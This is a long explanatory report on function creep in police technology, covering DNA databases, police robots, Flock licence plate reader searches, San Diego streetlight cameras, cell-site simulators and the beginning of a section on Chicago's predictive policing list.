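# Function Creep in Police Robots

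## What is function creep, and what counts as a police robot?

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the ones its approval covered. Denmark's police DNA database is a well-documented case. The Danish parliament created it in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault, arson and battery, and police could register only people charged with those crimes. The first matches, in January 2001, were to burglars, although nobody had mentioned burglary in six years of political debate about the database. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) found in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that police on the island of Bornholm had spotted a gap in the law, and that most other districts then adopted their method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglary scenes outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. Parliament widened the law in 2005, about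 five years after the practice began.

Police now buy robots as well as databases. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes machines that answer emergency calls, survey accident sites, patrol, look for missing people and reach barricaded suspects. Officers can steer these robots from a safe distance and send them into places that people cannot easily reach. The worry is that a machine approved for one of these jobs will gradually be used for others. Judging that worry requires a fairly exact definition of function creep, because many new uses are not creep.

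### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", mostly as a criticism, but for a long time nobody had analysed it. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops set out to do so in *The concept of function creep* (2021), and defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

"Imperceptibly" describes how the change comes about. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of "creep". Each step looks like a little more of what the system already did. On Bornholm, the police were still collecting traces at crime scenes, sending them to a laboratory and searching a database, and the law allowed each of these acts.

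"Transformative" means that the steps add up to a change in kind. Koops describes this change as non-linear, though it looks linear. Within four years, a tool for catching murderers and rapists was being used mainly to catch burglars.

In the definition, "therewith" means that the change is contestable because it is imperceptibly transformative. If nobody noticed a transformation, nobody had the chance to argue about it. In his summary for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops used this point to separate creep from innovation. Both bring new functions, but creep raises a further concern because people have not properly acknowledged that the change needs discussion.

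Koops's phrase "proper activity" means what a system is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it can do. A teaching page on digital ethics, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which is for hitting nails but can also crush a skull. The page also raises the problem of who decides what is proper. For police tools, a practical answer is the authorized purpose, meaning the use stated in a law, vote, contract, grant or written policy when the tool was approved. This is narrower than proper activity, but an outsider can look it up. Residents may assume that a bomb-disposal robot will never hurt anyone, but that is not part of the authorized purpose unless someone wrote it down.

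In this report's adaptation of Koops's definition, function creep is a gradual change in what a system is used for that goes beyond its authorized purpose without an open decision to change it. Koops wrote about data-processing systems, which include robots with cameras and software. But many of a robot's important uses are physical, such as opening a door or carrying an explosive, so the definition has to cover what the machine does as well as what happens to its data.

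Koops used argumentation theory, the study of how people justify claims to one another, to examine the term. He concluded that a speaker who says "function creep" is pointing out that a change is bigger than it looks and asking for a debate about it. That debate can end in approval of the change. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay by Arif Kornweitz that is critical of the concept, summarizes the remedy Koops proposes. Those who run a system should regularly assess how it functions and discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep has happened, they should argue why the new use fits what the system is supposed to do and, where necessary, make that use more acceptable.

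Other studies also decline to condemn function creep outright. Prins's *Function creep* (2011) treats it as an inherent feature of innovation that carries risks for privacy and, less obviously, for data quality. *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009), a report by the Human Genetics Commission, Britain's genetics advisory body, goes further, calling function creep often beneficial and a source of real progress in many fields. One of its examples is a DNA database that the British government built to catch offenders and that was later used to identify victims of the terrorist attacks of 2001 and 2005 and the Asian tsunami of 2004. Similarly, in 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, and few people would object to that even if the robot's purchase papers did not mention such a use.

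### Whether creep is the exception or the rule

Kornweitz, who studies the ethics of AI in humanitarian work, thinks the term "function creep" is misleading. He writes that face recognition and other algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed", and that the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. He argues that calling each new use "creep" makes it sound like an accident in a system that is otherwise under control, rather than part of how such systems operate.

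His main example involves no change of function. The United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) keeps biometric data on aid recipients, which local partners help collect in conflict areas. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis firm with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to the United States. According to the WFP, Palantir had no access to the personal data. The mere possibility that the data could be used this way put the workers in danger. Koops's definition doesn't cover this case because the system's activity stayed the same.

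Kornweitz is also sceptical of limits engineers build in. Two legal scholars, Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, have proposed police software that pauses when a new use may be incompatible with the original purpose and waits for a person to clear it. Kornweitz answers that a pause can itself hurt people, such as those who can't get documents until the processing goes through. His more basic objection is that the belief in control by design is what lets function creep happen.

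This is a persuasive description of robots, since manufacturers sell many of them as platforms that accept different equipment, and buyers are paying partly for flexibility. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an authorized purpose. Kornweitz shows that nobody can determine a system's limits from its technology, but people write approvals, and a council can approve a machine only for searching collapsed buildings, whatever else it could do. His argument does change what approvers should expect. If repurposing is normal, they should assume that someone will want to use the robot for something else, and ask early on how they would find out.

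Sociologists have instead looked for the cause in the people who use the technology and decide to do new things with it. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, studied forensic DNA databases, chiefly the Norwegian one, which had grown considerably the year before. Bøge and Lauritsen summarize the study's explanation in three parts: users are creative, the technology is open to more than one interpretation, and the "moral terrain" shifts once a surveillance system is in place, so that people accept what they would have refused at the start.

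Bøge and Lauritsen accept the last point but think users' creativity is not enough either. The Bornholm police needed three things. A new laboratory technique could extract a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt, where the old one had needed visible blood or semen. Burglars often left cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind. And the law barred the police from registering identified burglars but let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene, so they could compare a suspect's blood sample with the stored traces without registering the suspect. The first burglar they caught this way matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. The national police reportedly followed the case closely.

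Bøge and Lauritsen also describe a case in which creep stalled. European governments agreed to link their national DNA databases into one searchable network by August 2011. Some countries had no database, some governments lacked the majority to change their laws, the profiles used different genetic markers, and much of the software was incompatible. Five years after the deadline, the network only partly worked. Two episodes from one country's database, chosen to illustrate a general theory, are weak evidence for it, but they do refute the idea that surveillance tools spread automatically. They also suggest where to intervene. Had the Danish law covered unidentified traces as well as named people, Bornholm's detectives would have had to ask parliament first.

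### Telling creep from open expansion and from misuse

Function creep differs from open expansion, where a body with the authority to do so votes for a wider use, and from misuse, where an individual breaks the rules, though critics often call both "creep." An officer who looks up a former partner's car through a license plate reader (a camera system that records passing vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database) has broken a rule that still stands, and the remedy is discipline. In function creep, the new use becomes the institution's ordinary practice.

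Four facts are enough to distinguish function creep from open expansion: the authorized purpose, who set it, the later use, and who approved that use. The Danish database underwent both, a few years apart.

| Case | Authorized purpose | Who set it | Later use | Who approved the later use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish DNA database, 2000–2004 | Investigating listed serious crimes | Parliament | Solving burglaries through unidentified traces | Local police forces | Function creep |
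| Danish DNA database, 2005 | Investigating listed serious crimes | Parliament | Registering people charged with burglary, drug dealing and most other crimes that carry prison | Parliament | Open expansion |
| An officer's private search (hypothetical) | Finding vehicles linked to crimes | Police department | Tracking a former partner | Nobody | Misuse |

These distinctions are less clear in practice. If supervisors know about private searches and let them continue, the misuse starts to become function creep. The Danish vote of 2005 was open, but it came after the police had made the new use routine, which makes it a weaker kind of decision than one taken beforehand.

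People use the term "function creep" loosely, as in the case of American prescription-monitoring databases. These began as tools for prescribers, and in many places the police now search them in criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 paper on medical data, presents this as function creep. But state laws explicitly gave the police access, so by the four facts it is open expansion, and people who object can complain to their legislature.

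Sweden is a harder case. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi traced half a century of surveillance law there. In the early 1970s parliament allowed telephone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organizations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not, usually three people a year at most, and described this as a serious departure from normal legal safeguards. In the late 1980s an official committee called any further exception "out of the question". In 2007 the government gave the Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance and defended them as nothing new, citing the old law as the precedent. Each step went through parliament, so the four facts again point to open expansion. Naarttijärvi still thinks the word "creep" fits, and by Koops's definition he has a case, because a public vote makes somebody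 accountable for a decision without guaranteeing debate about it, and here the government presented a change of kind as a small one.

Naarttijärvi also describes a related process that cannot be identified from the four facts. He calls it safeguard rollback, in which the purpose stays the same but the protections weaken. The 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. The Security Service found that hard to show, and in 2015 a looser test of "significant risk" replaced it. The new test was looser still for people connected with a suspect organization.

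Function creep is hard to identify or prevent unless the original purpose was stated precisely. The Human Genetics Commission observed that creep is often possible because nobody clearly defined or regulated the original function. It recommended both a precise definition and effective regulation, and said the regulation is useless without the definition. The same problem affects purpose limitation, the legal rule, best known from European data protection law, that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. British law let the police use the national DNA database for purposes related to preventing or detecting crime, among others, and the Commission pointed out that many functions could fit that phrase. Kornweitz adds that it is often unclear what makes a purpose incompatible, and that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the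 rule. On paper, a robot approved for "public safety" could hardly undergo function creep, because that phrase covers almost anything the police might do with it.

### Five routes to a new use

Creep can reach a police tool in at least five ways.

1. A new task for the same device. A system that controls workers' entry to company grounds can, in Kornweitz's example, also track their attendance.
2. A new attachment or new software. Face recognition turns a patrol robot's camera from a way of watching a street into a way of identifying the people on it.
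3. New users or recipients of the data. By 2004 the Danish police were routinely exchanging DNA profiles with other European forces, although parliament had intended the database for Danish investigations.
4. New groups or offenses targeted. Britain's DNA database went from a store of offenders' profiles to a database of suspects, the Human Genetics Commission complained in 2009, and the Mail & Guardian reported its finding that Parliament had never formally debated the database's establishment.
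5. An emergency use that becomes a precedent. In 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed an active shooter with it, and police in San Francisco and Oakland later sought authority to use robots equipped for force.

The routes to function creep can combine. Bornholm's detectives used a new laboratory technique to reach a new class of offender, and the Dallas police improvised an attachment in an emergency. The Californian requests came after Dallas, though not necessarily because of it, and went through public channels. San Francisco approved its proposal, then revoked the approval after a backlash, so what may have begun as an emergency precedent was eventually decided in the open.

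### What makes a machine a police robot

Scholars disagree about how to define "robot", and some legal scholars doubt that a good definition is possible because robots overlap so much with ordinary machines and computers. Isaacs and colleagues use the common "sense, think, act" test, which they take from the law professor Ryan Calo. Under this test, a robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings, processes that information and then acts on the world. A police robot is such a machine that police use, on the ground or in the air.

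The test is broad. It includes the wheeled or tracked robots that bomb squads have long used, drones, walking robots (usually four-legged, such as Boston Dynamics' Spot), robots that officers can throw into a building, and robots that swim. It excludes fixed cameras, which sense but do nothing physical, and crime-prediction software, which has no body. However, the equipment that police can add to a robot blurs the line between robots and other surveillance tools. An arm can open doors and pick things up, while thermal cameras, microphones and radar extend what the robot can sense. Some police robots also carry license plate readers, which they can move around to look for cars.

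"Think" is the loosest part of the test, since it covers anything from steadying a camera to choosing a route. Isaacs and colleagues therefore place robots on a scale of autonomy, the degree to which a machine can pursue a goal without human intervention. The scale starts with remote control, where an operator steers every movement, as with most bomb-disposal robots. At the next level, the robot assists the operator, for example by avoiding a wall it has been steered towards or by managing its grip when the operator wants to lift something. Under supervisory control, a person sends the robot to a location, watches its progress and can override it. At the highest level, the operator sets a general goal and the robot works out how to achieve it. Some machines can already patrol without human supervision.

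A single robot can sit at several points on this scale, depending on the task, and scholars disagree about how to define autonomy and how much it should matter to regulators. A robot can also become more autonomous while its purpose stays the same. Suppose an officer steers a robot on patrol around a subway station by hand, and a year later, after a software update, the robot makes the same rounds alone. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of automated benefits systems, notes that the concept of function creep describes systems that start doing more than their designers intended but does not explain systems that keep the same role and perform it differently. To catch this kind of change, an authorization would have to set out how much the robot may do by itself as well as name its task.

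## How have police surveillance tools spread beyond their first purpose?

License plate reader software logs each search and the reason the officer typed, which leaves an unusually detailed record of how police use a surveillance tool. In 2025 journalists and researchers began to obtain these logs through public records requests. They found that police had searched for immigrants on behalf of federal agents, for a woman who had ended a pregnancy, for families who might live outside a school district, and for officers' own former partners. Some of these uses are function creep, some are misuse, and a few are hard to classify.

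### How a shared plate search works

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, dominates the American market for license plate readers. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and they recorded 20 billion plate scans a month. School districts, homeowners' associations and shopping centers also lease the cameras.

1. A roadside camera photographs every passing car. Software reads the plate, notes the color, make and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, and stores all this with the time and place in Flock's central database.
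2. The agency that leases the cameras decides who else may search its data. It can share with nobody, with named agencies, with everyone in its state or with police nationwide. An administrator turns on the feature called "National Lookup" by ticking one box.
3. An officer types a plate number or describes a vehicle, and enters a reason. The officer needs no warrant. The software then searches every camera network open to the officer's agency.
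4. The software returns the sightings. Officers can also put a plate on a "hot list" and receive an alert whenever a camera reads it.
5. The software enters the search in the logs of the officer's agency and of each agency whose cameras it covered. An entry gives the user, the time, the plate, the number of networks and the reason, but not the results.

Police surveillance tools can spread beyond their first purpose when agencies share data. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights, in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), found that police in Renton, near Seattle, listed 91 organizations that shared data with them directly, while their logs recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. A council that approves a few cameras for its own roads may supply data to thousands of agencies whose laws and priorities differ from its own.

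### Searches for immigration enforcement

The technology news site 404 Media broke the story in May 2025. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 lookups that state and local police had run at the federal government's request, as an informal favor to it, or with a possible immigration focus. The count came from the Danville, Illinois, police department's search log, which anonymous researchers had requested and which recorded searches of Danville's cameras by police across the country. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, had no contract with Flock.

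Other logs gave similar results. Colorado Newsline counted more than 1,400 immigration-related searches of Denver's 111 cameras between June 2024 and April 2025, mostly by police from other states (*Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs*). The 74 found such searches in the logs of Texas school districts (*ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown*, 2026). A parent who supported cameras at a school gate is unlikely to have expected that use.

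Washington State is the best place to apply the four-fact test, because state law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. University of Washington researchers requested records from 48 agencies and found three ways that federal agencies got access to local police networks. At least eight local agencies had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten others that had not explicitly authorized it. Local officers also ran searches for federal officers. On May 23, 2025, for example, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office searched 89 networks twice and gave the reason as "ICE".

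The ten agencies' exposure was probably related to the national setting, but the researchers could not establish whether local administrators had enabled it. Journalists in Colorado uncovered the same kind of access that August. Flock attributed the access to a previously undisclosed pilot program and admitted that it had "communicated poorly". Lynnwood, Mount Vernon and Olympia, which listed no partners outside Washington, had no Border Patrol searches in their logs.

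The authorized purpose of Flock's data was local police work within state law, but later uses included finding people for deportation. Administrators, individual officers or Flock's default arrangements allowed this without a vote by any elected body. This is function creep through new users of the data. Some of the Border Patrol's searches were not this kind of creep, because agents gave reasons such as narcotics trafficking, which is ordinary criminal work.

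The test gives a different result in places that cooperate with ICE openly. Florida's wildlife police regularly ran searches for the agency, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. If Florida law allows this, the searches may be within the officers' own authority, but they can still exceed the purpose for which a city in another state installed its cameras. In a shared system, the camera owner's purpose has to be the authorized one, because the owner's residents are the people who agreed to the recording.

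Adding totals from different logs could count the same search many times, because one search of 89 networks can appear in 89 logs. The totals also exclude any immigration search that an officer labeled "investigation".

Police can also use Flock's cameras for immigration enforcement without running a search. The cameras can compare each passing plate with federal lists of wanted vehicles, including one called "Immigration Violator", which ICE alone compiles. When a camera reads a plate on that list, the local agency gets an alert and may stop the car or call ICE. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked agencies around the country for their settings and reported on the first 13 replies in June 2026. Police in Sparks, Nevada, had enabled the list while their public web page still named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

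Flock did not create federal interest in plate data. Stanley (2025) notes in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that civil liberties lawyers had documented ICE using a system run by Motorola, a Flock competitor, in 2019.

### The search for a woman who had an abortion

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, ran two camera searches and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered 17,684 cameras over a week. The second covered 83,345 cameras on 6,809 networks over a month, including cameras in Washington and Illinois, where the law protects abortion. Reporters at 404 Media found the entry in search logs later that month.

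The sheriff said that the woman's family feared she was bleeding to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock adopted this account and called the coverage misleading. In a report he wrote almost a month after the search, the sergeant said that officers had mentioned a large amount of blood and that he was worried about the woman's welfare.

EFF then obtained the incident report and the lead detective's sworn affidavit, which contradict the sheriff's account. The woman had taken the medication more than two weeks before deputies heard of it. Her partner had reported her, and the affidavit did not mention blood or worried relatives. Deputies opened a "death investigation" under the same case number that the sergeant entered in Flock. They asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge her, and prosecutors told them that Texas law did not allow it. A week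 later, the woman went to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head. Deputies initially thought she wanted to discuss the abortion. Her partner now faces charges over the assault.

The documents show that the search was part of an investigation in which officers considered charging the woman. They do not establish the sergeant's motives, which may have included concern for her welfare. Investigating a reported death was ordinary work for the Johnson County sheriff's office. But the sergeant also searched cameras in Washington towns, including Yakima and Prosser, for a purpose that state had rejected. Function creep is a gradual change of use, so this search alone does not meet the definition, but it shows how far sharing had already extended the use of the towns' cameras beyond local crime.

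### Small uses that became routine

One of the strongest examples of function creep comes from Buford City Schools, a Georgia district of about 6,000 pupils whose own police can search Flock's license plate data. Between January 2025 and March 2026, they ran more than 375 searches to check whether families lived in the district, according to an EFF analysis of millions of searches. These checks made up more than half of their plate searches in that period, and three quarters in the first three months of 2026.

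A spokesperson defended the practice, saying that the district is sought after and has continuing trouble with residency fraud. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, who ran 35 searches about students, pointed out that a false residency statement may be a felony, which would bring the searches within a contract that allows "bona fide investigations" of crime. That is a fair point about the wording, but Flock and its customers had promoted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars, violent offenders and missing people, and checking where a child lives is a different use. In Buford, the institution itself adopted the new use, repeated it and defended it. Unless the district's approval mentioned residency, this is function creep through a new kind of target.

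EFF found that officers at several agencies ran searches for job background checks, and officers at 26 agencies ran searches about noise complaints. Police in Ridgeland, Mississippi, ran both kinds, although a former chief had told the press that the cameras helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence".

Police have also used the network to investigate protests. Over 3,900 agencies logged more than 12 million searches between December 2024 and October 2025, and EFF found that hundreds were connected to demonstrations, including at least 38 by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The protest searches EFF found were fewer than one in 10,000 of the total, but its count misses any for which officers gave only "investigation" as the reason. Some of the searches may have concerned real crimes at a protest, which police would ordinarily investigate.

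New software has also expanded what police can do with existing cameras. Flock added a search that accepts a written description, and officers have used it to look for people instead of vehicles. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes hundreds of these searches, such as one for a "person on skateboard", and some mentioned the target's race.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

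In 2024 a woman in Jefferson, Georgia, noticed that her former boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town, always seemed to know where she had been. She put up cameras at home and paid a mechanic to look for a tracker on her car. Eventually he texted her that he had used Flock, claiming to have looked once. She later learned from a website that collects police search logs that he had searched for her and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State agents arrested the chief three months later, and he died before trial.

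A Washington Post investigation, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of these cases, investigators or prosecutors said the targets were the officer's current or former partners, their new partners, or women the officer wanted to meet. Of the 50 cases, 46 involved Flock equipment.

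By the four facts, these searches are misuse, except perhaps where supervisors ignored them. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job over 192 improper searches, said that "pretty much everybody" in his department misused the system. His chief answered that an audit had found only one offender. In Jerome County, Idaho, a sheriff used a plate reader system to search for his wife's car several times a day and said he was testing its reliability. The state's attorney general declined to prosecute, partly because Idaho has no separate offense of misusing a plate reader.

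The stalking cases are relevant to function creep mainly because they show how little anyone checked officers' searches. A department that overlooks 600 searches for one family would be unlikely to notice a slow shift in the kinds of crime its officers look up.

### What Flock and the states changed

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, at first resisted calls to restrict his customers, telling Forbes in 2025 that "no one elected me the police chief of America". After the Border Patrol disclosures that August, the company put federal agencies in a separate category and removed them from statewide and nationwide searches. By August 2026 Flock stated on its website that federal sharing was off by default and that ICE had no direct access, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*. Local officers can still run searches as a favor to federal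 agents.

Departments could require a case number for each search from July 2025, and from April 2026 they could turn on a tool that flags suspicious patterns, such as many searches for one plate at night. Both were optional, and about one in four agencies had turned on the pattern tool when the Post published its findings.

*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced a larger set of changes eleven days after the investigation appeared. By the end of 2026, Flock would make the tool compulsory and require case codes for every police search except emergency searches, which supervisors would review. It would lock out users whose activity looked abnormal. Cities would be able to limit outside agencies to chosen offenses, such as stolen vehicles or violent crime, and block immigration searches. The company also cut its recommended storage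 time from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current period.

The offense filter is the change most relevant to function creep because it lets the cameras' owner specify a purpose in the sharing settings. It still relies on what the searching officer enters, and EFF had argued after the Texas case that an officer can reuse a valid case number or type something vague.

State rules on police plate readers vary. Thirteen states require police to audit their use, and at least eight have made misuse a crime. In late September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered agencies to audit searches monthly, require a "legitimate purpose" for each one, and delete records within 30 days unless an active investigation needs them. Lartey (2026) reported in October, in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, that Wyoming legislators were considering a bill that would let police keep records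 for only three minutes. Lartey also described an officer in San Jose, California, who looked up a woman for his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence. The department fired him, but prosecutors brought no charges, at least partly because the state's law on unauthorized searches does not cover plate data.

Cities canceled at least 39 Flock contracts in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Dropping Flock does not always mean giving up the technology, since two Colorado agencies switched to its rival Axon (Salon, 2026). Federal agencies also have other sources of data. Sundberg (2026), in *How ICE continues to obtain WA state data*, reported in November that the border agency was drawing heavily on Washington's driver licensing records through Nlets, a network that police forces use to exchange data.

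### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego police found a new use for cameras that another part of the city government had bought. In December 2016, the city council approved a plan to install energy-saving streetlights and fit more than 3,000 of them with sensors. Officials presented the sensors, which included video cameras, as a way to cut costs and collect data on traffic and parking.

San Diego detectives first obtained streetlight footage in August 2018, for a homicide investigation. By August 2019, the Los Angeles Times reported, police had used the streetlights in more than 140 investigations. The department, which had written its own rules for access, said it reserved the footage for serious crimes. Voice of San Diego, a local news organization, later obtained records of the requests, some of which were for vandalism and illegal dumping cases. In the summer of 2020, it found that police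 had searched for footage at least 35 times in connection with the protests that followed George Floyd's murder.

The council authorized the streetlights to save energy and collect traffic data, but the police department itself approved their later use for criminal evidence. This fits the definition of function creep, and it happened by two routes, since the cameras first acquired a new task and the task then spread to lesser offenses. Some council members said they had not understood that the lights could film for the police. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras shut off until the city had rules for them. In 2023 the council voted for a new set of streetlight cameras with plate readers and an explicit police purpose. This was an open expansion, because opponents could argue about the real proposal.

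### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one model, imitates a phone tower. Nearby phones connect to it, which lets police identify them or locate a particular phone. American police acquired many of these devices after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when federal money for counterterrorism was plentiful.

The Michigan State Police bought cell-site simulators, which imitate cell towers to locate phones, in 2006, saying it needed them to find terrorists. Records obtained by the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed 128 uses in 2014, for crimes from homicide to burglary and fraud. None involved terrorism. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used its device about 4,300 times since 2007, and New York City police disclosed just over 1,000 uses between 2008 and May 2015. Those two totals show how common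 the devices became in ordinary policing, but only the Michigan records allow a comparison between the stated purpose and the actual cases.

In Michigan, a grant-funded purchase set the devices' authorized purpose, and the police extended it to ordinary crime on their own authority. This went unchallenged for years, partly because police forces had signed agreements with the FBI not to discuss the devices. However, the intended use may not have expanded over time. An agency applying for counterterrorism money has a strong incentive to write about terrorism, and detectives may have planned to look for robbers from the start. In that case, the stated purpose was too narrow when the agency wrote it. Anyone relying on the paperwork is misled either way, but the remedy in that case is to check the original justification, because watching for later changes would come too late.

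### Did wider use solve serious crimes?

Police argue that broad access makes plate readers useful. The police chief of SeaTac, Washington, told his city council in October 2025 that national searches let officers follow a suspected crime across state lines, as Sinclair (2025) reported. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and vendors, says officers usually need plate data at once and a warrant could delay their response to a threat. Police credited Flock as a primary tool in finding the alleged gunman after the December 2025 mass shooting at Brown University, according to The Marshall Project (2026). Langley says police use Flock in more than a million solved crimes a year, and that in July 2026 alone it helped detect over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars.

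Flock Safety's totals are weak evidence of what its cameras add. One study estimated that Flock helped solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. According to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Flock employees carried out the study, and one of the two academics who oversaw it later raised concerns about the method. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock* says one in five solved cases involved its technology, but that figure comes from a survey in which police departments gave their own estimates. Detectives might have solved many of those cases without the cameras.

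Independent research gives the police some support but is more cautious. The best recent evidence is a 2026 working paper by S.M. Mourtgos and I.T. Adams, who used national crime data and found that vehicle thefts fell by 11 percent after Flock cameras went live. Flock Safety supplied the deployment data but did not pay for the study. The paper's evidence on arrests is weaker because arrests were already rising before the cameras arrived. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* summarizes earlier work as showing that the readers may help police solve car thefts and robberies under certain conditions, but that results on preventing crime are mixed.

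Local evidence on license plate readers is mixed. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* reviews a study from Charlotte, North Carolina, that found almost no relation between the cameras and the number of cases solved. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car theft and property crime fell after the camera network expanded, but the city had started another crime program in the same month. In *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026), journalists at the Atlanta Community Press Collective found that Atlanta's share of solved crimes had not improved.

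Plate readers probably reduce car theft, and they sometimes help police find a dangerous person quickly. Cities were told about both uses when they bought the cameras. The studies do not measure the benefit of using them for residency checks, noise complaints or searches on behalf of ICE. Individual successes such as the Brown case support sharing data across state lines for violent crime, and a city could allow that while refusing the rest.

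### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

Almost every case above came to light because a woman became suspicious, a reporter requested a log, or a department ran an audit after other departments had found offenders. 404 Media's early count, reported by Tom's Hardware, was 18 officers who had tracked romantic interests, most of them discovered through the person they followed. The Post counted at least 50 officers in August 2026. By that autumn, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, listed 197 incidents, a broader category that includes wrongful stops. Many entries date from July 2026 onward, when departments began to audit in earnest. The rise probably reflects both more abuse and more searching for it, but the figures can't separate the two.

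Forty-six officers are known to have misused Flock, about one in 3,000 of its roughly 140,000 active users. An investor in the company called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number", but the count leaves out any officers who weren't caught. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the audit tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent.

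The logs often don't show why officers ran a search. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice learned that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la". An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that officers there had linked fewer than 3 percent of their searches to a criminal case. Some agencies have never opened their logs. The city of Sedro-Woolley, Washington, refused the university researchers' request, saying that no records existed because it had not run the reports.

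The evidence is also biased toward cases of function creep. Reporters and advocates search the logs for words such as "abortion" and "immigration". San Diego and Michigan drew attention because their tools spread, while tools that stayed within their purpose, such as cameras used only to find stolen cars, attracted little study. The known cases show that function creep happens, how it happens, and at least how often it happened in the places that disclosed their records. Estimating how common it is would require a random sample of searches, including those marked "investigation", and someone with access to the case files to check each one.

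## What happened to predictive policing tools after they were introduced?

License plate readers spread to new uses partly because they find cars, as buyers expect. Predictive policing tools, which use past police records to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it, have a more mixed history. Some acquired uses that nobody had approved, and others did not work. A city can guard against failure by asking for evidence of accuracy before it buys, but that would not prevent function creep, because an accurate tool can spread to new uses as easily as an inaccurate one.

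### How records become a map or a list

PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, used a police department's crime reports to mark boxes of about 500 by 500 feet where it expected a particular type of crime during a particular shift. Officers were supposed to deter the crime by patrolling these boxes. Its model drew on earthquake research, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. But Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, argue that the main calculation is little more than a moving average of past crime.

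Software that scores individuals uses police records to give people points for arrests, for their associates or for appearing in police reports. Officers then concentrate on those with the highest totals. The European Union now bans some prediction of this kind.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop its Strategic Subject List and a successor. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the models were meant to predict who would become a victim or offender in a shooting. The pilot began in 2013 as a prevention program. MeriTalk quoted its directive, which set the goal of telling people on the list about the consequences of gun violence for them and their community.

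The first version used only two facts about a person: how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims, and how many homicide victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. Recent links weighed more. The score therefore estimated the risk of being killed, not of killing someone. Police staff adjusted the results using their own intelligence and sent 426 names to district commanders.

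In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and found that headquarters had given them almost no direction. Most districts told officers to visit the people on the list or to make contact if they noticed them. Nobody mentioned the list in about two thirds of the 48 command presentations the researchers watched.

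The police would not assign people to the list at random, but some people with high scores had been left off it. For comparison, the researchers drew on a pool of 17,754 former arrestees with links to homicide victims. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history, police contacts and other respects, and followed everyone for a year.

- Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed.
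- They were 39 percent more likely to have some recorded interaction with the police.
- They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This rests on nine arrests among listed people, against five in the matched group.
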